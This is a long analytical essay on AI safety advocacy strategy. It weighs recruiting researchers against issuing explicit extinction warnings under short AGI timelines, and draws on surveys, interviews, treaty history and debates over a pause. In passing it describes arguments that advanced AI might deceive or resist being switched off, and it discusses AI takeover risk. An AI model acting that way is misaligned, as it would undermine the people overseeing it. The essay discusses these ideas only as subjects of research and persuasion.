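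Papers also slow outreach. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organization Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But three months is a small part of even a two-year timeline, and researchers can post a preprint without waiting for reviewers. The time it takes to write for outsiders is a better reason to skip papers than the time it takes to publish, but skipping them has meant less outside scrutiny of the field's ideas.

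### Whether to plan for the likeliest date

Leong himself noted that most chances of success may lie in longer timelines. Perhaps almost nothing anyone does now will help if AGI arrives in three years. If so, it makes sense to plan for the futures in which people can still make a difference. Suppose there is an even chance that AGI comes within seven years, and that an advocate could reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if it does and by three points if it comes later. Three quarters of the reduction in risk she can expect to achieve then comes from the longer timelines.

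Several people have argued the opposite. One reader in the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines* agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. This reader put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. Besides these odds, the reader argued that a world with AGI soon would be more dangerous, leaving more risk to remove, and would resemble the present, making it easier to plan for. The reader also expected work aimed at an early date to stay fairly useful if AGI came later, and thought work aimed at a late date tended to carry over less well if AGI came early.

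Forethought took a position between these views. It estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research was automated by 2035 than if it was automated by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. At the top of that range, someone who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do more good in the 2027 case only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there. Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can act immediately meet that condition. It thought funders should usually plan for somewhat later dates, because money is hard to spend well when nobody has time to train new staff. It called the note rough and was not very confident in the numbers.

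Extra years also let a movement grow. Forethought put the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, the community would grow by a factor of between two and six in the eight years from 2027 to 2035. It grows by recruiting, so anyone who stops recruiting because AGI might come in 2027 gives up most of that increase if AGI comes in 2035. Hurrying at the end would make it hard to recover the loss, because some work has what Ord in 2014 called "serial depth", meaning that people must complete its stages in order, as builders must finish one story of a skyscraper before they start the next. Training a researcher who then trains others is work of this kind.

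These arguments don't justify slow recruitment for someone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive within three years. But few forecasters are that certain, and a person who gives substantial probability to both early and late dates has a reason to want some people preparing for each.

### The lead time of laws and treaties

Most of the warnings of 2023 and after were meant to lead to something else, such as a pause, a law or an international agreement. A warning can look much faster than a training program because it can reach millions of people in a day, but those people can't stop a laboratory from training a model. The fair comparison is therefore between how long it takes to get useful research from a recruit and how long it takes to get useful restrictions from a warning.

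Public pressure takes a while to build. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht wrote that advocates have to make AI safety prominent with the public, then channel that attention into an organized constituency that presses policymakers. More than two years after the pause letter, he judged the efforts to build a popular movement to be in their very early stages. NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) compares AI with climate change, where grassroots activists and increasingly desperate scientists worked for decades before Greta Thunberg's protest gave the movement its defining moment. The article also warns that by the time people can fully see the risks of AI, it may be too late to act, a concern that is partly about how long public campaigns take.

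Advocates also spread warnings through some of the slow activities that the argument is supposed to count against. Ord listed writing a book and building a movement, along with founding a research field and training students, as work that takes years to have an effect. MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 included plans for a short book. A book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Soares was due about sixteen months later, two weeks after Leicht wrote his essay. By Ord's estimate, such a book would need another year or more after publication to have much effect.

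Even after a campaign wins public support, legislation takes time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, with its requirements phased in after that. A campaign can influence an existing bill much sooner than it can persuade somebody to write one, so the warnings of 2023 may have had a quicker route to influence in Europe than in countries with nothing drafted. But the AI Act did not halt frontier AI development, and a halt would be harder to pass.

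A worldwide halt would need an international agreement, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer is one of the more encouraging examples. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments agreed on a convention in Vienna that contained no binding cuts, and two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after the *Nature* paper, and it came into force in January 1989. It required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they didn't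 agree to eliminate them until 1990.

On the simple curve used above, the chance that AGI has not arrived after thirteen years is about 37 percent if the median is nine years and about 11 percent if it is four. Both figures are well below the corresponding chances for the seven years that Leong's program needs to produce its first capable researcher. But the warning about CFCs also had an early benefit, the American ban on spray cans, which came after four years. With a nine-year median, the chance that AGI has not arrived by then is about 73 percent. Comparing the first benefit of recruitment with the last benefit of a warning would be the same mistake as judging Leong's program by its nineteenth year, this time in recruitment's favor.

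One treaty isn't enough to establish how long an AI agreement would take. Most warnings don't lead to a treaty, and people remember the ozone case because it went well. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and industry could develop substitutes, whereas governments would be giving up the most advanced AI, which they expect to make them richer and more powerful. But AI might frighten governments much more than a gradual loss of ozone did, and frightened governments sometimes act within weeks, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The possible delays vary widely, so nobody can assume that warnings would work faster than recruitment.

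A warning would work faster if companies acted on it without a law. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement of May 2023 and could have slowed their own companies, but those companies went on to train more powerful models. Signing the statement was evidently much easier than letting competitors get ahead, so campaigners want rules that bind every company at once, and for those they have to wait for governments.

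### The missing comparison

Short timelines lower the value of recruitment that takes many years to produce results. To justify switching to warnings, an advocate also needs to show that they would do more good than the best alternative use of the same effort, taking into account early and late AGI dates and the chance that each plan fails. Alternatives include safety research that she could do immediately and quicker kinds of recruitment, such as the talks with established researchers that Woodside had in mind. 80,000 Hours, for instance, accepted that AGI might be close and planned to recruit more people.

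*Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022) draws a different conclusion from the shortage of time. It argues that if the technical problems are "truly insurmountable in the time we have left", advocates should shift to social solutions, by which it mainly means changing how the AI industry thinks and behaves. The author was a little baffled that building the field had not been everyone's main focus all along. In the author's view, moving some researchers into safety work would not be enough while the rest of a multibillion-dollar industry carried on as before. The author admitted that changing the industry in time might also be impossible, but thought it seemed less impossible than solving the technical problem independently.

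One commenter in the forum discussion of Ord's *Broad Timelines* came closer to supplying the missing step. The commenter thought people worked too much on solving alignment and too little on lengthening timelines. The less time remains, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment, so each extra year becomes more valuable. The commenter therefore thought a pause was the best answer if timelines are short. This is a real reason to prefer a successful pause to a slow research program. But the commenter conceded that the choice also depends on how achievable each option is, and a badly needed pause may still be nearly impossible to get.

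A pause would also leave work for recruits to do. A commenter on *Reshaping the AI Industry* pointed out that even if the whole industry took the danger seriously, this would only buy time, because somebody would still have to solve the technical problems before people could use advanced AI safely. If a warning led to a ten-year halt, the students an advocate had thought it pointless to train might have just enough time to become useful. Whether to train them anyway depends on how likely the halt is and whether their research would succeed, which MIRI doubted.

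## The argument for technical framing even when time is short

Short timelines can also be a reason to keep the conversation technical. Persuading a skeptical researcher that AI might end civilization could take years, if it works at all, but an advocate can persuade her in minutes that today's models fail in unfamiliar conditions, because she has seen it happen. If that belief is enough for her to start useful safety work, an advocate with little time might do better to skip the argument about civilization.

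### A third of the field

Hendrycks made this case around 2021 in a commentary on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for a newsletter that summarizes safety research. The paper listed enough problems to occupy thousands of researchers, and he wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on them. He wrote that agendas concerned only with AGI "will simply not get enough market share in time".

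If other AI research outweighed safety research by 49 to 1, as *Reshaping the AI Industry* estimated, safety had about 2 percent of the field's effort, and its share would have to grow nearly seventeenfold to reach his target. That would take almost thirteen years if the share grew 25 percent a year, and about four if it doubled every year. On a short timeline, only something that spreads very quickly could reach the target. Hendrycks thought this ruled out asking people to accept AGI first, which he called a "nonstarter" for most academics and many researchers in industry.

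He planned to attract researchers with interesting problems and to make work on safer systems prestigious. A researcher who publishes on robustness because it helps her career doesn't need to share his fears, and neither do the students who copy her. He expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and companies more willing to adopt them. He also thought making AI systems reliable would take many small improvements in quick succession, more than a few dedicated people could supply. He saw little hope of interesting researchers in unprecedented risks if they would not deal with existing ones.

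Technical agendas also take time to develop, though. Hendrycks began collecting ideas for the paper five years earlier, and he thought a version written one year earlier would have been far more confused, because he needed about a year to get his bearings after GPT-3. If researchers need a year to revise an agenda after each surprising model, and surprising models keep coming, the agenda will often be out of date. His claim about what academics would tolerate also predates ChatGPT, and by May 2023 he was asking them to sign a statement about extinction.

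### Evidence for people who can act first

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argued for technical work. In her footnote to MIRI's January 2024 update, she accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term. But she expected more from influencing decision makers at AI laboratories and building an academic consensus on the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

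She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, about why AI is dangerous and what would reduce the danger. She wanted to direct such arguments at laboratory decision makers, regulators and the scientists who advise governments, and contrasted this approach with public communication that relied on philosophical arguments. She also wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to work on safety standards. Her priority for the next year or two was to find out how regulators could use measurements correctly.

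Thiergart's plan suits a short timeline because it begins with people who can act without waiting for a legislature. A laboratory can add a test before it releases its next model. A law against dangerous systems also isn't of much use until somebody works out how to tell which systems are dangerous. The plan's weak point is the laboratories' willingness to act. Their leaders had already signed the extinction statement and kept training larger models, so a lack of evidence was probably not the main reason they didn't slow down. Her approach looks better for decisions that require less sacrifice from the laboratories, such as how to test a model or protect it from theft.

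Thiergart was defending the use of technical evidence, not silence about extinction. The earlier agendas combined the two, but an advocate can present technical evidence and still discuss extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), for example, is a technical agenda that is open about existential risk. However, its intended readers were AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject, and it did not try to convince them that a catastrophe was likely. It therefore gives little idea of how many other researchers such candor would put off.

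Several people in the field shared Thiergart's preference for experiments. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their movement had made. Nine said it relied too much on theoretical arguments, eight said it was too insular, and four said some of its voices pushed views that were too extreme or weird. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical research, saying there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical, which suggests that Thiergart was asking for something researchers had only recently been able to produce.

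David Krueger, another of the 17, thought advocates should be less afraid of sensational language such as "AI might take over", because it gets attention and states the concern clearly. He also wanted them to give policymakers more technical information, including demonstrations of dangerous behavior. All 17 already took existential risk seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. McLean's results therefore reflect the preferences of some insiders and provide little evidence of what works on the researchers they hoped to recruit.

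### The loss of new ideas

The reader of MIRI's update who compared alignment to the search for the ether was worried about people moving into policy work or existing research agendas. This reader wanted more of them to develop their own approaches from different starting assumptions, and feared that a general mood of hopelessness would discourage them from trying.

The comment's numbers make this objection serious. If only ten to twenty people have ever tried an original approach, moving five of them into policy removes a quarter to half of them, while adding little to a worldwide campaign. The researchers may also be poor campaigners.

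The reader's historical examples are less convincing. The reader cites Newton, Darwin and Einstein to show that conceptual progress can come fast and look unimpressive to outsiders until it suddenly makes sense to everyone. But people remember these three because they succeeded. Darwin also worked on his theory for about twenty years before he published *On the Origin of Species*, so a breakthrough that seems sudden to the public may have taken longer than a short timeline allows.

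Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's best-known researchers, had a more radical reason for discounting the loss. According to another footnote in the update, both thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. Moving today's researchers into policy would be a small loss to anyone who believes this, but a large one to someone who thinks ordinary scientists have a fair chance.

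The same objection applies to Hendrycks's plan to have thousands of people working on well-defined problems, since the reader wanted a few people with unusual ideas. A field could have both, but a campaign that uses respectable topics to attract large numbers will probably not attract many people with unusual ideas.

### What researchers liked reading

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a small 2022 pilot in which Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns looked for evidence on framing. They chose authors at random from three large machine learning conferences, and about 28 of them went through eight introductions to AI safety, some of which were recorded talks. These participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined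 ranking, in which Gates and Bowman roughly tied, as did Schulman and Russell.

| Overall preference | Reading or talk | Place in the assigned order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | Second |
| 2 | Vael Gates, on researchers' perceptions of AI | Sixth |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | First, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment | Seventh |
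| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | First, with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, on current alignment work | Fifth |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | Fourth |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, on existential risk from power-seeking AI | Third |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material that other machine learning researchers had written for them. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and several disliked philosophical arguments or an emphasis on existential risk. The essays by Cotra and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, so advocates who picked their own favorites would probably have picked badly for this audience.

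The pilot can't show how much of the preference was due to framing, because participants knew who had written what. Steinhardt is a machine learning professor and Carlsmith is a philosopher, and participants had said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. Gates, who was not a machine learning researcher, came second, but participants may have been polite about a talk by somebody running the study.

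They also all received the readings, about three and a half hours of material, in the same order. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the results very well, because people rated Gates's talk highly even though it came near the end. But Carlsmith's talk came directly after the favorite and was the first to argue at length that advanced AI was a serious danger, so it may have drawn some of the irritation people felt at that idea.

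The differences near the top were small as well. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and a reader who ran a statistical test found that the gap could easily be due to chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is better evidence, as is the agreement between the rankings and the written complaints.

A larger gap in the study is that it measured approval, while advocates want to change researchers' beliefs or work. A researcher could dislike Carlsmith's talk and still leave it more worried, or enjoy Steinhardt's essays and continue the same work. One commenter also criticized the assumption that the arguments were sound and only needed better presentation. Some researchers may have disliked an argument because they had found a flaw in it.

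### Ninety-seven direct conversations

Earlier that year Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two major conferences. The interviews addressed advanced AI directly. Gates asked whether AI with something like the abilities of a chief executive or a scientist would ever exist, and when. Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous, using the example of an AI executive told to maximize profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Another argument was that such a system would have reason to prevent people from switching it off.

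At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers accepted the argument about designers' intentions and 58 rejected it, so at least 18 did both. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

These results are evidence against the idea that researchers won't discuss advanced AI, but a lasting effect on a person's beliefs does not imply agreement. The follow-up was a yes-or-no question that did not cover which way the beliefs had moved. Of the people who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with 60 percent of the rest. The interview may have made some skeptics take the idea more seriously, or it may have given them better reasons for disagreeing.

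The manner of the interviews probably mattered. Gates thought it helped to be noticeably friendly, to know the arguments reasonably well and to have academic status. The format also gave people time to raise an objection and get an answer. No comparison group of researchers had an equally long and friendly conversation about robustness, so nobody can say whether patience, personality or the subject itself had the effect. The interviews do suggest that calm discussion of the larger danger is possible, and that advocates who warn against alarm need not avoid the topic altogether.

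Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, came to a similar view after several years of conversations, mostly with doctoral students in Europe while he was one himself. People were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with existential risk, and more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how to control a powerful model or see what goes on inside it. Many of his conversations still turned to extinction, but only after about half an hour. He also found that saying "We're all gonna die" was less persuasive than saying that there were plausible arguments and the experts were uncertain.

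Hobbhahn's method depended on tone and the order of topics. Like Hendrycks, he tried to give people a way into the subject from their own work. He sent them papers, including the 2016 and 2021 agendas, because they took a paper more seriously than a blog post. The conversations became easier over the years, but he could not tell how much of this was due to his improved skill, his greater seniority, or AI having advanced enough for people to picture the danger.

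Gates also found in interviews that the further away researchers thought AGI was, the less interested they were in working on alignment. Hobbhahn had a similar impression of senior academics, who seemed to take safety seriously mainly if they expected AI to transform the world soon. An advocate who never mentions AGI avoids an argument about timelines, but does nothing to change the beliefs about timelines that seem to separate interested researchers from uninterested ones.

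### What researchers know of the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academics. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought that people generally overstated those risks, and 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many did not know AI safety vocabulary. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of the term, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

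Field suggested that skepticism might come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, which would favor patient explanation. People who knew more of the terms were less likely to think that others overstated the risks, but the correlations were weak, the strongest being -0.23. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read the literature. The sample included ten safety researchers, who probably knew the terms and were already concerned.

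Field's survey casts some doubt on the claim that technical framing spreads ideas quickly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* named scalable oversight as one of its main problems in 2016. Almost a decade later, 58 percent of the survey's respondents, and 63 percent of the academics, had at most heard of the term. Some of them may have worked on the same problem under another name, but the term had not become common knowledge in the field.

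Field also came fairly close to testing framing directly. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. Russell's was a measured account of the alignment problem, Leopold Aschenbrenner's was a vivid near-future scenario, and an essay by Bill Joy warned mainly about other technologies. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated Russell's excerpt most favorably, but no reading changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per reading, and each reading took less than five minutes, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

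A newer study provides limited evidence about audiences who already know the arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after Soares spoke at Harvard and took part in a moderated discussion. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who described their knowledge as expert, none raised it and two lowered it.

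This only loosely fits the view that blunt arguments work better on newcomers than on specialists. These experts were people who said they knew the arguments about existential risk well, and may not have been machine learning researchers. They had also heard the case before, so the talk had less that could change their minds. Nobody gave a technical talk to a similar audience for comparison.

### Whether the recruits work on the right problems

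People who enter AI safety without sharing its central concern may end up working on something that has little to do with that concern. One reader of the pilot raised this worry about gentler introductions, and MIRI already thought most of the field was missing the core difficulties. If they are right, rapid growth could produce a large safety community that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

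Adversarial robustness shows how this might happen. One robustness researcher tries to stop a sticker from fooling an image classifier, while another tries to stop a powerful AI from fooling the program that scores its behavior. Hendrycks considered the topic relevant to existential risk because a system trained on an imperfect measure of what people want may learn to exploit the measure's flaws, so the measure has to hold up under strong optimization. The second project tests this more directly, but the first may be easier to publish on, and a researcher who has never heard how robustness relates to existential risk has little reason to prefer the second.

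Hendrycks tried to prevent this by choosing problems whose solutions would be useful whatever the researcher's motive. In the same commentary, he explained how each problem on the 2021 list bore on existential risk. Detecting unusual inputs, for instance, could also help people notice deceptive systems or someone engineering a dangerous microbe. He pointed out that researchers still had no handwritten-digit classifier that stayed reliable on strange inputs, although they had long ago solved the ordinary version of the task. On this view, solving easy problems is a step toward solving hard ones.

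How much drift his plan can tolerate depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose technical framing attracts 200 researchers and one in twenty does work that reduces the risk of catastrophe, while explicit arguments attract twenty and half of them do. Either way, the field gains ten people doing that work. Technical framing does better if it attracts more than ten times as many people, or if more than one in twenty of its recruits do such work. If some of its other recruits make AI more powerful without making it safer, technical framing needs a larger advantage.

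*Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many of the scores correlated closely with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A researcher can raise such a score by building a more capable model, then report the improvement as progress on safety. But this finding doesn't show whether the people who designed or used the benchmarks lacked the central concern.

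Researchers who share the concern can also misdirect their efforts. According to Transformer, Hendrycks called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail what happens inside a network, "misguided", and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers from the safety community tended to reinvent existing methods. Hobbhahn also learned from his conversations that academics already had a rich literature on interpretability and robustness. When time is short, repeating published work is a serious mistake, and technical contact with academics is one of the simpler ways to avoid it.

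Some writers reject the narrow test of relevance. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticizes the tendency to limit the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds a great deal of practical safety work on current systems. It warns that an existential framing might exclude committed safety researchers with other approaches and lead people who doubt predictions of existential risk to resist safety measures. On a broad definition, a researcher who makes a medical model more reliable is still doing safety work. That definition reasonably describes the field, but an advocate who turned to outreach because she feared extinction still needs to know whether the work makes extinction less likely.

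A more useful defense is that some academic work bears on the larger problem, whatever its motive. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the forum writer technicalities estimated that academics in neighboring areas contributed at least as much as effective altruists did, to within a factor of about ten. The writer was confident that the contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular estimates, which rested on a series of rough guesses.

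There is very little evidence about what recruits went on to do. In Gates's follow-up, 12 people said they had taken a new action at work, but the question was yes or no, so we don't know what they did. Hobbhahn knew of people who had entered AI safety after talking to him, but he found that people who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to describe their existing research as safety work, which he admitted he had also done. He attributed this to academic incentives, since a doctoral student who changes topic may struggle to publish. Technical framing makes this relabeling easier, but Hobbhahn saw it even though many of his conversations covered extinction.

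Persuading people of the danger may not be enough to change their work either. Of the 97 researchers, 55 answered Gates's question about working on alignment, and 13 of those were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Fifty researchers answered both this question and the one about the argument on designers' intentions. About a third were interested in alignment research or already doing it, both among those who accepted the argument and among those who didn't. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unconvinced about working on alignment, so the comparison probably overstates the skeptics' interest. Still, it suggests that a convinced researcher also needs something definite to work on, which the technical agendas were written to provide.

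Arkose, a nonprofit that recruited experienced machine learning professionals, combined the two approaches. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held calls with 311 people, averaging 37 minutes. They introduced existential and catastrophic risks directly, then discussed research directions related to the person's expertise and suggested jobs or funding. Of the 52 percent who gave feedback right after the first call, 78 percent, or about two in five of everyone called, said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. These were unusually willing listeners, since only 2.3 percent of those Arkose invited by email responded. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. When a reader asked whether it had tracked later careers or research, it replied that privacy made specific successes hard to share and offered only a graph of self-reports after six months.

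## The argument for explicit warnings whatever the timeline

Some advocates of explicit warnings would make the same case even if AGI were thirty years away. They think it was always wrong to expect talk of extinction to put listeners off, as people who favor technical framing usually do. In their view, most audiences have never heard the argument about extinction, vague messages produce weak laws, and experts who hide what they believe mislead the people who rely on them.

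### Reasons that need no date

Gabriel Alfour thinks the main obstacle is that people haven't been told about the risk of extinction. He devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs lawmakers on that risk. *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026) described four steps in winning a policy: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. Alfour thought most AI policy organizations worried too much about persuasion, and therefore about respectability and the Overton window. In his experience persuasion was the easiest step, since lawmakers already want everyone to stay alive. But most of the lawmakers he met had never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk, and lawmakers will ignore a danger they haven't heard of, however soon it might arrive.

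Nate Soares of MIRI was more concerned about advocates who do reach officials but then ask for too little. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest answer was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, possibly starting in as little as three years. Soares couldn't share all the details, so nobody can check the story. He concluded that people notice when a request doesn't match the fear behind it, and that someone who believes everybody may die but asks only for an annual report seems to be hiding something.

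Soares used "courage" to mean saying things plainly, which he thought was compatible with politeness. One reader, who disagreed with him about much else, pointed out that the plain statement could be that the risk is real and society should do more about it, rather than that everyone will die. Another thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, because the listener may wonder whether you think they're an idiot.

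*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) makes a simpler, moral case that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever your intentions. Connor Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, where Alfour also worked. One reader objected that he took iron supplements once a week without telling anyone, which left people with a false belief about him but was hardly a lie. A follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, defends the view that lies of omission are lies. The supplement example shows that the duty to speak depends on how much the listener needs to know, but a minister deciding how to regulate AI does need to know if an adviser thinks it could kill everyone.

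Holly Elmore, who leads the protest and lobbying group PauseAI US, argued in April 2025 that advocates should choose a plan that works on many timelines and spend less time on forecasts. She thought a pause met this test because campaigners can ask for it however fast AI develops. She had seen people give up projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster but worse ones. A critic replied that careful forecasts had won the attention of people in government who would otherwise have worked on other problems. Elmore did rely on AGI being fairly near, since she wrote that the risk had been "too high and too close" for at least two years, but she objected to changing plans whenever an estimate moved.

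Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, made a similar point about the danger itself. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people in AI safety and governance, conducted after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users and two White House advisers had declared fears of imminent AGI refuted. Most of the interviewees had lengthened their timelines slightly, but Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even if AGI were possible only within thirty years, many people should be working on it. Both were explaining why the danger deserves attention, not how bluntly to describe it, so someone could agree with them and still prefer the respectable research problems that Hendrycks recommended in 2021.

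### Whether anyone was hiding anything

In their essay, Leahy and Alfour claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed that all progress toward AGI should already have stopped, and that there was a more than 10 percent chance of everyone dying if it continued. According to Eric Neyman, who worked for Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, they accused Christiano of hiding his beliefs to promote responsible scaling policies. These are company commitments to add safeguards, or to stop, when models reach certain capabilities.

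Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He had often said that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this seemed costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of risk. This position is much milder than a call for an immediate stop, but he seems to have believed it.

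Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher friendly with many of the groups the essay attacked, called it misleading and needlessly adversarial. He thought Leahy and Alfour had confused a pause in training larger models with a pause in everything that makes AI better, including chips and algorithms. If laboratories stop training larger models while chips keep improving, they may advance very suddenly when the pause ends. Greenblatt thought a sufficient pause would require chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down, which would be extremely hard to arrange. He thought a major reason people didn't simply call for a pause was the technical difficulty of working out which kind would be better than well-designed safety policies.

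Greenblatt also disputed the claim about private beliefs. He roughly guessed that the overall risk was 35 percent, but thought that well-designed scaling policies could bring it below 5 percent if a regulator required them. Someone with those estimates can consider the danger enormous and still think that measures short of a halt would reduce it. He agreed that people and organizations should state clearly how large they think the risk is and what policy they would ideally want, and he found it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to look respectable and gain power.

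Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, separated the warning from the policy more sharply. He volunteered that he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for fifty years, and he agreed that people should be open about catastrophic risk. But he didn't want to press everyone to endorse a pause. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that warming was a real danger, and that the cause was hurt when they were pressured to say that shrinking the economy would solve it. His answer leaves the case for explicit warnings mostly intact but drops the demand for a pause that usually accompanies them.

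Another reader, Eli Tyre, gave some support to the charge of concealment. He had talked with people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, and he thought many of them said true things but left out beliefs that would sound too strange. For example, they might argue for regulation because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, without mentioning that they also feared AI taking over. He described himself as far from the center of AI policy, so his impression can't show how common the habit was.

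### What this implies about the earlier approach

If explicit warnings were right whatever the timeline, shorter timelines can't have justified them. Shorter timelines only gave advocates more reason to hurry, by making delay riskier. On the simple curve used earlier, an advocate who puts off her warning for a year runs about a 2 percent risk that AGI arrives first if her median is thirty years away, and about a 16 percent risk if it is four.

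It also follows that leaving extinction out of the 2016 and 2021 agendas was a mistake even at the time. Alfour accepts this. In 2026 he complained that the safety community was ten years late in informing the public and its leaders, which dates the error to 2016, the year of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Elmore's argument applies only from about 2023. Soares had been urging candor for a few years, but he told Yudkowsky that the time was right for a book only after he noticed in private meetings that officials were responding to the message.

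Alfour's argument assumes that people would have listened in 2016. MIRI was surprised by how well the public received its warnings in 2023, but by then anyone could try ChatGPT. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recalls that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an earlier explicit warning, reached the best-seller list in 2014 and was part of the reason for founding OpenAI. A blunt book could find a large audience that early, but some of its readers responded by trying to build the technology themselves. Explicit warnings may work best once people have seen enough of AI to picture the danger. If so, the right moment depends on what current systems can do, and an advocate could recognize it without a forecast.

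### Reactions to a blunt book

Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also wrote to people they were only very slightly connected to, such as an economist whose son had grown up with a friend of theirs. Almost all of them thought the subject important or were alarmed by it, and most offered an endorsement.

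Soares was open about how he had selected this evidence. Few of the famous strangers he emailed replied, and most elected officials and people who worked in AI declined to comment. No member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. He tried to keep a table of every attempt, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can calculate an overall response rate. Seven people are also too few to represent a profession, and nobody sent a more cautious book to similar readers to see whether they would have liked it as much. The praise is reasonable evidence that serious people outside AI would put their names to a blunt warning in 2025, but weaker evidence that such a warning changes policy.

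Soares's other case was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares noted that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, both then senators, had talked about regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He took this as a sign that politicians hadn't understood the bill as a response to the threat of extinction.

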